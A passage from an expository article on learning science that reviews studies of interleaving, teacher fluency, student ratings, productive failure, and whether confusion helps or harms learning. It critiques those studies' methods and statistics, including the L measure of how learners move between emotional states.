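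Explanations helped somewhat. In the next three experiments, some participants learned after the test that 90% of people do better with interleaving. Others also read that blocking merely feels easier, and a third group read why interleaving works. In a last experiment, the researchers separated the methods completely by having people study one set of artists and take a test on it before starting the other.

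| How people studied | What they were told | Share who judged interleaving more effective |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods in one session | Nothing | 12% |
| Both methods in one session | 90% of people do better with interleaving | 40% |
| Both methods in one session | The same, and that blocking feels easier | 35% |
| Both methods in one session | The same, and why interleaving works | 44% |
| Each method with its own test | Nothing | 46% |
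| Each method with its own test | The full explanation | 75% |

Among people who received the full explanation and had studied the interleaved set first, 93% chose interleaving, the highest share of any group. Clear evidence from their own results, combined with an explanation of it, was much more persuasive than either a warning or a statistic.

Some of the doubters had reason to doubt. The 90% figure came from earlier research, and in the experiment where participants learned their scores, only 45 of 75 had done better with interleaving. A person's score on 24 paintings is partly luck, but someone who thought blocking had suited her better may have been right. Yan and colleagues also caution that interleaving is not best for every kind of material, and they tested participants within minutes, so their results provide little evidence about lasting memory.

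Difficulty doesn't help by itself. Some researchers have suggested that making material harder to read, such as by using an awkward typeface, leads people to think more carefully about it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review, notes that other studies dispute this. Spacing, self-testing and interleaving make learners retrieve and compare what they are supposed to learn, while an awkward typeface only makes the text harder to read. A student who finds a lesson hard can't always tell whether the difficulty is helping her learn.

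### Fluent and enthusiastic teachers

Several experiments have changed only the teacher's manner. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two versions of a short video lesson. The lecturer stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently in one version, and avoided eye contact and spoke haltingly in the other. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. However, in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found that a lecturer's delivery can sometimes affect learning too.

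An instructor's expressive manner can hinder learning. In *Instructors' expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners' prior knowledge is low*, primary school pupils watched video lectures by instructors who were either expressive or restrained. In both experiments, pupils found the expressive version more satisfying and thought the content was easier. Pupils in the first experiment, who knew less about the topic beforehand than those in the second, learned more from the restrained version. Pupils in the second experiment learned about equally well from both.

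Motz and colleagues tested enthusiasm in the same experiments that showed the benefit of spacing. Before studying the Indonesian words, students watched either an enthusiastic or a neutral video of an instructor explaining the task. In the larger experiment, with 199 students, they rated the enthusiastic instructor clearly higher for enthusiasm (3.5 against 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4). A week later, students who had watched the enthusiastic video remembered an estimated 1.6 more words than those who had watched the neutral one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 fewer to 5.4 more. The study doesn't establish that enthusiasm helped, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

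Students who had seen the enthusiastic videos left fewer test questions blank, but their extra answers were mostly wrong. Software that counted answers would have recorded those extra answers as higher engagement.

These videos lasted about five minutes and contained only instructions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a teacher who is enthusiastic for a whole year. In a 1963 experiment that Motz and colleagues describe, a teacher gave school classes one lesson enthusiastically and another indifferently, and 19 of 20 classes remembered the enthusiastic lesson better. Later results have been mixed, and the experiments that randomised students most carefully found little or no effect on learning. An enthusiastic teacher may still persuade students to take another course in the subject, which a memory test would not measure.

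### Videos that begin with the wrong answer

A clear explanation can fail because students already hold a wrong idea and don't notice that the explanation contradicts it. Many physics students believe that an object moving at constant speed must have an unbalanced force pushing it along. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, tested whether videos should confront such beliefs. They randomly assigned first-year students at the University of Sydney to one of four videos on Newton's first two laws of motion.

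All four videos contained the same correct physics. The first was a concise lecture, and the second was a longer version that added interesting related facts. In the third, the speaker stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. The fourth was a conversation in which a student held the same misconceptions and a tutor questioned him until he gave them up. Students answered the same 26 questions before and after watching.

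Students learned very little from the concise lecture. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) reports that they got about six of the 26 questions right before watching it and did about as badly afterwards. Yet they described the video as clear, concise and easy to understand, and said it took moderate mental effort to watch. The videos with misconceptions produced much larger gains than the lecture, by 0.79 SD for the single speaker and 0.83 SD for the conversation. Muller has since said that students found these videos more confusing and put more effort into watching them.

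In the experiments on seductive details, adding material to a short lesson made it worse, but here the added material addressed the mistaken ideas that kept students from understanding the lesson. Students who knew little physics gained the most, and students who knew more weren't harmed by hearing mistakes they didn't make.

The experiment took place online, which weakens it somewhat. Muller and colleagues analysed only 364 of the 678 students who took part. They excluded people who had not finished, had watched several videos, had rushed through the questions or had already scored almost full marks. If a more demanding video drove weaker students away, it would look more effective than it was. The second test also came immediately after the video and repeated questions the students had just seen.

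### Student ratings of teaching

If students favour lessons that feel easy, course evaluations should be a poor guide to how much students learn from an instructor. The best test is a large course in which different instructors teach the same material to separate sections and all students take a common exam. Early meta-analyses of such courses found that students of highly rated instructors did somewhat better on the exam. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017), Uttl, White and Gonzalez reanalysed this evidence and added newer studies. The correlation came mostly from small studies. Large studies showed little or none, and the updated analysis found no significant relationship overall. They suggest that universities concerned with learning may want to abandon ratings as a measure of teaching.

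Kornell and Hausman (2016) draw a milder conclusion in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* They would keep the ratings, but not as the only basis for judging teachers. They reviewed studies that measured learning both at the end of a course and in later, related courses. Students of highly rated teachers did better on the final exam but tended to do worse in the later courses. Kornell and Hausman speculate that some teachers make a course hard in useful ways, which lowers their ratings but helps their students later.

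Another reason not to dismiss ratings altogether is that sections of one course share a syllabus, a textbook and an exam. Good and bad instructors may therefore differ less in their results than if each designed a course alone, and small differences are hard to detect. Students can also report things that exams don't measure, such as whether the lecturer turned up or treated people with contempt. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lessons in learning*, that evaluations seem "completely uncorrelated with actual learning", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

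### Can students learn to judge better?

Students might judge how much they have learned more accurately if they knew why their sense of it can mislead them. Deslauriers and colleagues tried explaining this to students in a later physics course that used active teaching throughout. Near the start of term, the instructor gave a 20-minute presentation on the evidence for active learning and on how a fluent lecture can create a false sense of understanding. By the end of term, over 65% of students reported that their view of active learning had improved, and 75% said the presentation had helped them feel more favourable towards it.

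Deslauriers also told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations had risen in every Harvard course the team had converted to active learning. He gave no figures and did not say that the presentation was responsible. The courses had changed in other ways, and students may have come to like the method once they saw their results. The survey has a similar weakness, because no comparison group took the same course without the presentation.

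Even if explaining the effect raises ratings, higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. A student who has been told that struggle is a sign of learning might give good marks to any lesson that makes her struggle, including one that is badly explained. Her ratings would be useful for choosing between lessons only if they were higher for lessons that later tests showed had taught more. The Harvard survey measured whether students had come to like active learning, not whether their ratings matched how much they learned.

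Learners may judge study methods more accurately if they look at a new example after studying and predict how they will do on the test, rather than say which method is better in general. In one of the painting experiments, 43 people finished studying, saw a new painting by each artist and rated how likely they were to recognise that artist's work on the test. Their ratings averaged 69 out of 100 for interleaved artists and 60 for blocked artists. They were right to rate the interleaved artists higher, although most people in these experiments chose blocking when asked which method was better.

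Most rating forms ask students for a general verdict on a lesson or a course, often as soon as it ends and before they have tried to use what they learned. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving students an exam as early as possible so that they can see how much they have actually learned. An early exam would probably improve students' judgment, but its scores would also give the instructor more direct evidence of learning than the ratings do.

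## How can confusion lead to learning?

Deslauriers and colleagues found that Harvard students learned more in an active class than in a lecture, and most of the students they interviewed mentioned confusion in the active class. Several psychologists think this confusion helped them learn, though it may have been only a by-product of harder work. In these psychologists' view, people become confused when something doesn't fit what they believe, and they learn from the thinking they do to make it fit.

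### From a wrong belief to a better one

D'Mello and Graesser illustrate the process with the common belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Suppose a student who believes this watches a simulation in which an elephant and a pebble fall from a skyscraper without air resistance. She expects the elephant to land first, but they land together. She can't explain what she saw, and she is confused.

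She now has a reason to think about something she had taken for granted. She might run the simulation again, check whether it is broken, or ask herself why she expected the elephant to win. If she keeps going, perhaps with some help, she may find where she went wrong. She was right that gravity pulls harder on the elephant, but the elephant is also harder to get moving, by the same factor. Gravity pulls on an object of mass m with a force of mg, where g is the strength of gravity. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it equals mg/m, which is g. The mass cancels out, so the elephant and the pebble speed up at the same rate.

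Psychologists call the state between the contradiction and the new explanation cognitive disequilibrium. The idea goes back to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued that children rebuild their understanding when new experience doesn't fit it. D'Mello and Graesser treat confusion as the feeling that accompanies disequilibrium. They attribute the learning to the thinking rather than the feeling, so a confused student who has no time or means to think should learn nothing.

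The process can fail at any stage. The student may not notice the contradiction, like the students in Sydney who watched a clear lecture on forces and kept their misconceptions. She may notice it and blame the software. She may look for an explanation and settle on a wrong one, for instance that the pebble kept up because small things are more streamlined. Or she may find no explanation and give up.

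Something new doesn't always confuse people. In an experiment that D'Mello and Graesser describe, people who read unfamiliar poems tended to find them interesting if they were given the background needed to understand them, and confusing if they weren't. A small amount of well-chosen information may therefore be enough to turn confusion into interest.

### Learning at an impasse

VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, looked for the moments when tutoring works. Forty-two physics students took a test, spent three or four hours solving five problems with one of two experienced tutors, and then took the same test again. The tutor talked to the student by phone from another room while watching the student's screen. For each student, the researchers picked out principles the student had missed on the first test, found where each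 one came up in the session, and checked whether the student used it on the second test.

One principle was that you can apply Newton's laws to a knot. When weights hang from several strings that meet at a knot, the solution starts with the forces on the knot. Students often think the object they choose must have mass. In 14 of 32 sessions, the student picked the wrong object and the tutor pointed out the mistake. In 11, the tutor chose the knot before the student could try.

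The researchers counted an impasse whenever a student made an error, got stuck, or took the right step while sounding unsure.

| What happened when the principle came up | Cases | Student had learned it by the second test |
|---|---|---|
| The student reached an impasse | 62 | 33 (53%) |
| The tutor took the step | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| The student took the step correctly with no sign of doubt | 19 | 2 (11%) |

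The students in the last row got a step right but apparently did not know the principle. Most of these cases came from a single problem about the acceleration of a "two-block system", a phrase that revealed that they should treat the blocks as one object. The students followed the wording, and most of them missed the principle again on a test without that clue.

The table combines four principles. For two of them, almost every case began with an impasse, so nearly all the cases without one come from the other two. Those two weren't simply harder to learn, since students learned them in 19 of 25 cases with an impasse and in at most 5 of 32 without one.

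However, the researchers didn't assign impasses at random. The tutors corrected every error that students didn't catch themselves, so students who made an error usually received a correction as well as an impasse. The second test also came right after the session and used the same questions as the first. VanLehn and colleagues don't treat an impasse as essential, since earlier studies had shown people improving their understanding without one.

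The tutors' explanations mattered less than the researchers had expected. Students learned the rule about slowing objects more often if the tutor stated it in general terms. But when 22 students couldn't write down a standard equation for distance, the tutor derived it mathematically for eight of them, and none of the eight learned it. Seven of the other 14 did. For the knot principle, no kind of explanation made a detectable difference once the student had reached an impasse, although the numbers were too small to rule one out. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that tutors should let students get stuck, prompt them to find and explain the right step, and explain it themselves only if that fails.

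The researchers identified impasses from what students said and did, which does not show that the students felt confused. A student can make a mistake and accept the correction without feeling much. D'Mello and Graesser describe a 2004 study that links confusion to learning more directly. Observers noted the emotional states of 34 learners every five minutes as they used AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program. Of the states they recorded, which included boredom, frustration and engagement, only confusion significantly predicted how much people learned. Later studies of AutoTutor, which measured emotion in other ways, found the same positive correlation. But students who try to understand the material properly may be confused more often and also learn more, without the confusion causing the learning.

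### What happens if the confusion lasts

Confusion can end in understanding or in giving up. D'Mello and Graesser proposed a model of how students reach either outcome in *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*. In their model, a student absorbed in a task becomes confused when she meets a contradiction or an obstacle. If she resolves the confusion, she returns to engaged concentration, and this cycle might repeat many times in a good hour of study.

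If the student can't resolve her confusion, she becomes frustrated. Further obstacles may then confuse her again, so students can also move back and forth between confusion and frustration. If the frustration lasts, she stops trying and becomes bored. If a teacher or a program keeps her at the task anyway, she may become frustrated again. D'Mello and Graesser observed all three back-and-forth patterns in sessions with AutoTutor, though later tests of the model in other settings have given less consistent results.

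In their 2014 chapter, they added a zone of optimal confusion, in which confusion should help the most. The zone has lower and upper thresholds for the severity of the discrepancy between what the student expected and what she found, and for how long her confusion lasts.

| | Too little | In the zone | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the discrepancy | Below Ta: she doesn't notice it | At least Ta and below Tb: she is moderately confused | Tb or above: she is bewildered |
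| Duration of the confusion | Below Da: she turns to something else before working on it | Above Da and below Db: she tries to find the cause | Db or above: she risks frustration |

In symbols, the zone is Ta ≤ discrepancy < Tb and Da < duration < Db. (The chapter's formula has two signs reversed, but the surrounding text is clear.) A fifth threshold, Dc, marks a still longer duration after which the student risks getting bored and giving up.

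In the falling-objects example, suppose the simulation showed the elephant landing a hundredth of a second before the pebble. The student would probably see what she expected, so the discrepancy would be below Ta. If the program explained the simultaneous landing with the equations of general relativity, the discrepancy would be well above Tb for most beginners. Simply showing both objects landing together might fall in between.

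This remains only a possibility, because nobody had estimated the thresholds when D'Mello and Graesser wrote the chapter, and no accepted values appear to have emerged since. The two researchers had begun to fit curves to how quickly confusion fades in individual learners, but they left estimating the thresholds to future work and expected them to depend on the learner, the material and the task. In 2024, researchers in the field still described the evidence on how confusion and frustration relate to learning as inconclusive.

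This is a serious gap, because without values for the thresholds, any result fits the zone. If a student learns after ten minutes of confusion, we can say she was in the zone, and if she doesn't, we can say she left it. To test the idea, researchers would have to set the thresholds for a given group and task before seeing the test scores. Until they do, the zone is a reasonable description of what teachers already try to achieve, but teachers and programs can't use it to decide when to step in.

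### Two agents who disagree

In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser (2014) went beyond correlations by deliberately confusing learners. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, describes their work as part of a series of three experiments. Learners read short descriptions of scientific studies, many of them flawed, and judged the quality of each study. One description told of a miraculous new diet pill that had caused a large weight loss in a month, and learners were asked whether the study had used an appropriate control group.

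Each learner discussed the studies with two animated characters, a tutor named Dr Williams and a fellow student named Chris. The characters gave their opinions and then asked the learner for hers. The researchers varied whether the characters' opinions were right.

| Condition | Tutor's opinion | Fellow student's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| True-True (the control) | Right | Right |
| True-False | Right | Wrong |
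| False-True | Wrong | Right |
| False-False | Wrong | Wrong |

The characters contradicted each other in the two middle conditions. In the last, they agreed on something false, so a learner could notice a problem only if she knew or worked out enough to doubt them both. Schools Week's *Is confusion in the classroom really such a bad thing* raises the concern that such methods could give students misconceptions they had never thought of. In these experiments, the characters corrected all the misleading information before the conversation ended, and the researchers explained the deception to everyone at the end.

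The researchers measured confusion in three ways. They asked learners about it during the session. They played back recordings of each learner's face and screen and asked her what she had been feeling. They also looked at her answers to questions asked right after the characters gave their opinions, since someone who is unsure which opinion to believe will make more mistakes and answer less consistently. Learners were somewhat reluctant to admit that they were confused, and their answers to these questions revealed confusion they had not reported.

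The contradictions did cause confusion. Learners gained substantially more than in the control condition when the contradictions had confused them, and about the same when they hadn't. The advantage appeared on multiple-choice tests and on transfer tests, some of which required learners to find flaws in studies very different from those they had discussed.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't prove that confusion causes learning. The researchers could control who saw a contradiction but not who was confused by it, and the people who were confused may have differed from the others in ways that also affect learning.

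Suppose half the learners pay close attention and would score 70 after any version of the lesson, and the other half pay little attention and would score 50. The average in the control condition is then 60. If contradictions confuse only the attentive half, the confused learners will score 70, ten points above the control average, even though the contradictions taught them nothing.

However, in this example the unconfused learners would score 50, ten points below the control average, and the experiments found no such deficit. The confused learners did better than the control group and the unconfused learners did about as well, which is more what we would expect if the contradictions helped some people. Each learner also saw the characters agree in some discussions and disagree in others, which makes differences between people less of a problem. Some doubt remains because the researchers only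 failed to detect a deficit, and a moderate one is easy to miss in a small experiment. A learner may also have been confused mainly by topics she already half understood, and those may have been the easiest for her to learn.

Even if the contradictions helped, confusion may not have been the reason. A learner who hears two opinions has to compare them, and the comparison could teach her something and confuse her as a side effect. D'Mello and Graesser would partly agree, since they attribute the learning to the thinking rather than the feeling. A teacher deciding whether to plant contradictions needs to know the average effect on the whole class, including those who never notice anything wrong. That effect will be smaller than the gain among confused learners, and random assignment supports conclusions about the average much better than about the confused group alone.

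### Broken locks and false feedback

Besides presenting contradictory opinions, researchers can confuse people by explaining how a device works and then describing a fault in it. Graesser, Lu and colleagues (2005), in *Question asking and eye tracking during cognitive disequilibrium*, had people read illustrated texts about everyday devices such as a cylinder lock. They then described a fault, such as a key that turns without moving the bolt. People who understood such devices well asked better questions about the fault and looked more at the parts that could explain it.

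D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion and its dynamics during device comprehension with breakdown scenarios*, used the same method to study how confusion changes over time. In two experiments, people read about a device and then either tried to diagnose a fault or, in the control condition, reread the text. Afterwards they watched a video of their own face and rated how confused they had been from moment to moment. They reported more confusion when they had a fault to diagnose.

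The ratings followed two main patterns. Some people's confusion rose, peaked, stayed high for a while and then declined, which suggests that they had partly worked out the fault. Other people's confusion rose slowly and never peaked. Those who had partly resolved their confusion did better on a later test of their understanding of the device.

This fits the distinction between productive and unresolved confusion, but nobody can randomly assign people to resolve their confusion. The results of Graesser and colleagues suggest a simple alternative, that people who already understand devices better find faults more easily and also do better on tests about devices. Probably, resolving confusion both helps people learn and reflects what they already understood, each to some extent. To separate the two, an experimenter could give half of the confused people a hint that resolves the problem and then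 compare the two halves on a later test.

A harsher method is to tell people that they are wrong when they are right. Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser (2013), in *Who Benefits from Confusion Induction during Learning?*, analysed an experiment in which 167 undergraduates looked for flaws in descriptions of studies. Each student chose one of three diagnoses, and an animated tutor called it right or wrong. The tutor's feedback was accurate in two of the four sessions and false in the other two. The student then read an explanation of the issue, and the tutor corrected any false feedback before the session ended.

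Because people don't like to admit confusion, the researchers asked each student whether a classmate would be confused at this point. Students who had answered correctly reported more confusion when the tutor told them they were wrong than when it told them they were right. They also took longer to continue and spent longer reading the explanation. On the hardest transfer problems, students did best when false feedback had confused them. As in the experiments with two characters, this benefit depends on students becoming confused, which the researchers couldn't assign.

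Lehman and colleagues also looked at who benefited, using an algorithm to group the students by ability and "cognitive drive", which covered interest, effort and persistence. The table shows how often each group found the flaw in a new study. Near problems were similar to those in the lesson but had a different surface story, while far problems also differed in structure.

| Group | Right, told wrong: near | Right, told wrong: far | Wrong, told right: near | Wrong, told right: far |
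|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, high drive | 54% | 32% | 50% | 55% |
| Low ability, high drive | 47% | 17% | 58% | 23% |
| Low ability, low drive | 27% | 18% | 47% | 32% |

The able and driven students had the highest score in three of the four columns, but the groups differed significantly only in the first and last. Able students usually do better on tests, so their higher scores could have nothing to do with confusion. Lehman and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups after accurate feedback, which is evidence against that explanation. But the able group had only 32 students, and not all of them experienced every kind of feedback, so the study could have missed a real difference.

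Ability and drive made a detectable difference only among students who spent a long time on the explanatory text. This supports the idea that students learn from the work they do to resolve confusion, although more persistent students may simply read for longer. In two later experiments, Lehman tested ways to help people who were confused by the characters' contradictions. They learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the idea under discussion.

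Teachers should not respond to these results by lying about which answers are right. Students who find out will reasonably stop trusting the feedback, which is useful only if they believe it. Teachers can create contradictions honestly by showing students mistakes and labeling them as mistakes. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) studied a tutoring program that had students explain and correct problems labeled as wrongly solved. They inferred from the program's logs that students found this more confusing and frustrating than ordinary problem solving. Students also learned more from it. As with the two characters, the students may have learned from studying the mistakes, with confusion as a side effect.

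### Attempting the problem before the lesson

In productive failure, a teaching method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, lessons begin with an impasse. Students try to solve a problem that requires a concept they haven't been taught, and the teacher explains the concept only afterwards.

For example, a teacher might hand out the number of goals that three footballers scored in each of the last ten seasons and ask which player is the most consistent. Students who have never heard of the standard deviation might compare each player's best and worst seasons, add up the changes from one season to the next, or draw graphs. They rarely arrive at the standard formula. The teacher then explains what each attempt misses. Comparing the best and worst seasons ignores the other eight, and adding up the changes gives a different answer if the same seasons come in another order. By the time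 students see the formula, they know what problems it has to solve.

The active class at Harvard followed the same order on a smaller scale. Like the desirable difficulties, the method is meant to help students later. It gives them a reason to recall what they already know about the topic, shows them what they don't know, and prepares them to notice the important parts of the explanation. The method depends on that explanation as well as on getting stuck, because students who fail and never hear it may be left with only their wrong answers.

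*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 53 studies with 166 comparisons between students who tried problems before instruction and students who received instruction first. Those who tried problems first learned more on average, by 0.36 SD (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). Kapur invented the method and has an interest in its success, but people who disagree with him can at least check the meta-analysis.

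A press release from ETH Zurich, *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), gives a more striking figure from a university course. Students could attempt optional problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. In previous years, an average of 55% of students had passed. The pass rate among those who attempted the problems was 20 percent higher, and their marks were considerably better. This is much weaker evidence than the meta-analysis, because the volunteers were probably keener students. They also did more work in total, so the figure can't show that the timing of that work helped.

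Advocates of direct instruction, who think teachers should fully explain new material before students practise it, object to productive failure. The psychologist John Sweller, who developed cognitive load theory, argues that people can keep only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning the principle. On this view, beginners should study worked examples first, which avoid the search, and solve problems once they know enough to do it efficiently. Students who begin with hopeless methods lose time they could have spent on the right one, and some may remember the hopeless methods instead.

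Supporters of productive failure can reply that they don't ask students to discover the principle. Both sides want the teacher to explain it, and they disagree only about when. A student who fails to find the formula for the standard deviation hasn't wasted her time if the failure makes the later explanation easier to follow. The meta-analysis bears directly on this point because both groups in each comparison received instruction.

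Another objection is that the studies don't always isolate the effect of the order. In a productive failure lesson, the teacher often discusses the students' own wrong solutions and contrasts them with the right one. If the comparison group hears only the right solution, the benefit could come from that contrast, which a teacher could also provide by presenting typical wrong solutions, without making anyone struggle first. The more effective videos in Sydney took roughly this approach, raising common misconceptions and correcting them.

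The average also hides cases in which direct instruction does at least as well. According to Tech & Learning's *Study*, a magazine article about the meta-analysis, second and fifth graders did not gain the advantage that older students did. Starting with instruction was equally effective for procedural skills, such as Sinha's example of computing a standard deviation. Trying problems first appears to work much better when students need to understand why the steps make sense or apply the idea to a different kind of problem.

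Sweller's theory could explain the result with younger children, who know less and so have to search more blindly. The theory of cognitive disequilibrium could also explain it. To be usefully confused by the footballers' records, a pupil has to know enough to come up with a method and see that it gives a silly answer. A seven-year-old who has no idea what "consistent" means will be stuck without learning anything about why.

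## When does confusion help, and when does it harm?

In the experiments where animated characters contradicted each other, the researchers chose what would confuse people and cleared up the confusion before the end. In ordinary lessons, students also get confused by badly worded questions or because they missed the previous lesson, and some never find out what they misunderstood. Studies of such lessons conflict on whether confused students learn more or less than others.

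### Conflicting results

Two studies link confusion to greater learning. In the 2004 study of 34 AutoTutor users, only confusion significantly predicted learning. *The Affective Experience of Novice Computer Programmers* (Bosch and D'Mello, 2017) reports a laboratory study of 99 undergraduates who tried to learn some programming, then watched a recording of the session and said what they had been feeling at 100 points in it. Confusion and frustration both tended to follow errors and come before requests for hints. But students who were more often confused learned more, while those who were more often frustrated learned less.

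Larger studies in schools are less encouraging. In *Affective States and State Tests* (2014), Pardos, Baker and colleagues used affect detectors to estimate the emotions of 1,393 students from their logs in ASSISTments, an online maths program, and compared the estimates with the students' scores on a state maths exam. Students who seemed confused while answering the main problems tended to score lower, but those who seemed confused during the step-by-step help that follows a mistake tended to score higher.

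This could mean that confusion is useful when help is at hand. However, boredom followed the same pattern, and being bored by help seems unlikely to teach anyone maths. Perhaps instead able students, who seldom need the help, find it tedious or puzzling when they get it.

In *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System in Middle School*, San Pedro and colleagues (2013) studied 3,747 students who had used ASSISTments. Students whom a detector rated as more confused were less likely to go to college years later. The detector probably picked out students who were already finding school hard, since being confused by a math problem at age 12 can't do much to keep someone out of college.

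Karumbaiah and three colleagues reviewed studies of this kind in *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* (2022). In *Emotions in Action* (2026), Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues report that many studies found no relationship between confusion and students' results, some found a positive one and others a negative one. Most studies of frustration also found no relationship, but a few found a negative one, and a study of an educational game found a positive one.

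The results for engaged concentration and boredom are much more consistent. Engaged concentration was associated with better test scores, larger learning gains and a higher chance of going to college. A few studies found no relationship, but none found a negative one. Boredom was usually associated with worse outcomes, though some studies found no relationship and an occasional one found a slightly positive relationship.

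Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, also found boredom the more worrying state. They compared students in the Philippines and the United States who used a conversational tutor, a problem-solving game or a problem-solving tutor. Bored students tended to stay bored, and boredom was associated with gaming the system. Frustration passed sooner and did not appear to lead to gaming. Confusion and engaged concentration were the two most common states in all three programs.

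These are still correlations, but if a teacher knows only what a student is feeling, boredom is a better reason to worry than confusion. Detector errors may explain some of the disagreement about confusion. Another reason is that comparing students and comparing lessons can give opposite answers.

### A confusing lesson can teach more even if confused students learn less

In one experiment, Richey and colleagues found evidence that confusion can both help and harm learning. They randomly assigned 598 sixth-graders, about 12 years old, to practise decimals either by explaining and correcting problems labelled as wrongly solved or by solving the same problems themselves. The errors reflected common misconceptions, such as the belief that 0.625 is larger than 0.82 because it has more digits.

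People who read a log of answers can't reliably tell confusion from frustration, so the researchers combined the two. They trained a detector to estimate, for each problem, the probability that the pupil was in either state.

| | Ordinary problems | Worked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of confusion or frustration | 25% | 34% |
| Score right after the lessons | 64% | 67% |
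| Score a week later | 68% | 73% |

The gap right after the lessons could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 0.27 SD a week later was too large for that. As with the desirable difficulties, a test on the same day would have missed most of the benefit.

Richey and colleagues found that the pupils who were most confused or frustrated scored much lower on both tests (the correlations were about −0.7), and still scored lower when the researchers controlled for the pretest. The researchers had expected these pupils to learn the most. They concluded that pupils learned more from worked errors despite the extra confusion and frustration rather than because of it.

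An invented example with six pupils shows how this is possible.

| Pupil | Lesson | Share of time confused | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ordinary problems | 5% | 65 |
| Ben | Ordinary problems | 10% | 60 |
| Cara | Ordinary problems | 15% | 55 |
| Dev | Worked errors | 15% | 75 |
| Ella | Worked errors | 20% | 70 |
| Finn | Worked errors | 25% | 65 |

The pupils with ordinary problems were confused 10% of the time on average and scored 60, while those with worked errors were confused 20% of the time and scored 70. More confusion therefore goes with more learning when the two lessons are compared, but within each lesson, every extra five percentage points of confusion goes with five fewer marks. Cara and Dev were equally confused, but their scores are 20 points apart.

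If a researcher pooled all six pupils regardless of lesson, the correlation between confusion and score would be weakly positive, at 0.2. If the pupils within each lesson differed more from one another, the correlation would turn negative, as it did in the real experiment.

The comparisons disagree because confusion has more than one cause. Finn may be more confused than Dev because he knows less about decimals, which would also lower his score. But his lesson makes all three pupils more confused because they have to work out why a plausible answer is wrong, and that work teaches them something.

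Confusion is therefore a reasonable signal of which pupils in a lesson need attention, but it is a poor guide to which lesson to give. A teacher who sees that Finn is more confused than his classmates has reason to check on him. If worked errors confuse the whole class more than ordinary problems do, she should wait for a later test before she drops them. A program could easily make the wrong choice if its developers noticed that confused pupils get low scores and made it avoid confusing tasks, because it would then choose ordinary problems.

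The real experiment is harder to interpret than the example because the detector partly measured mistakes. Of the 37 measurements it used, the number of wrong attempts carried the most weight, and the people who labelled the training data had looked for repeated wrong answers. A pupil who keeps getting decimals wrong in practice will probably also get them wrong on a test, whatever he feels. The pretest only partly corrects for this, since mistakes during practice are further evidence of what a pupil doesn't know.

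The detector may also have exaggerated the difference between the lessons. Each worked error had four or five steps, compared with two or three for an ordinary problem, so pupils had more chances to go wrong. The difference in scores a week later is the firmest of these results, because it doesn't depend on the detector and comes from a randomized comparison.

Confusion and frustration were linked to a slightly smaller drop in scores among pupils whose lesson used worked errors than among other pupils. Richey and colleagues suggest that trying to make sense of an error is a more productive struggle than not knowing how to solve a problem. That may be right, but this difference between the lessons accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

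### Does confusion lead to frustration and then boredom?

Much of the worry about confusion comes from D'Mello and Graesser's model, in which students who can't resolve their confusion become frustrated and then bored. If students usually followed this path, a program that detects confusion could give early warning of frustration and boredom. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues tested whether students usually follow it in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, and found a statistical mistake in some of the earlier evidence.

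Researchers usually measure these changes of state with a number called L:

L = (P(next | previous) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next))

For the change from confusion to frustration, P(next | previous) is the share of confused moments followed by frustration, and P(next) is the share of all next states that are frustration. If confusion makes no difference to whether a student becomes frustrated, the two are equal and L is 0. Researchers have therefore read an L above 0 as a sign that the change happens more often than expected by chance.

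In several studies, including the ones that introduced the model, researchers first removed consecutive repeats, shortening "confusion, confusion, frustration" to "confusion, frustration", for example. This makes sense if the question is where students go when they stop being confused, but it changes the value of L expected by chance. If four states are equally common, frustration makes up a quarter of the next states. With repeats removed, a confused student can only move to one of the three other states, so by chance alone frustration comes next a third of the time. L is then (1/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), which is 1/9, or about 0.11. For n equally common states, it is 1/(n − 1)².

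In the first of D'Mello and Graesser's two studies, L for the change from confusion to frustration was 0.06. This was significantly above 0, so it seemed to support the model, but it is below 0.11, the value expected by chance. By the same standard, six of the other ten significant results in the two studies are also below chance.

Karumbaiah and colleagues then applied the corrected standard to 12 datasets from earlier studies, whose participants ranged from kindergarten pupils to graduate students. The table shows how often the six changes in the model happened compared with chance.

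| Predicted change | All datasets | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration to confusion | More often | More often | Less often |
| Confusion to engaged concentration | No clear difference | More often | Less often |
| Confusion to frustration | Less often | Less often | Less often |
| Frustration to confusion | Less often | No clear difference | Less often |
| Frustration to boredom | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
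| Boredom to frustration | Less often | No clear difference | Less often |

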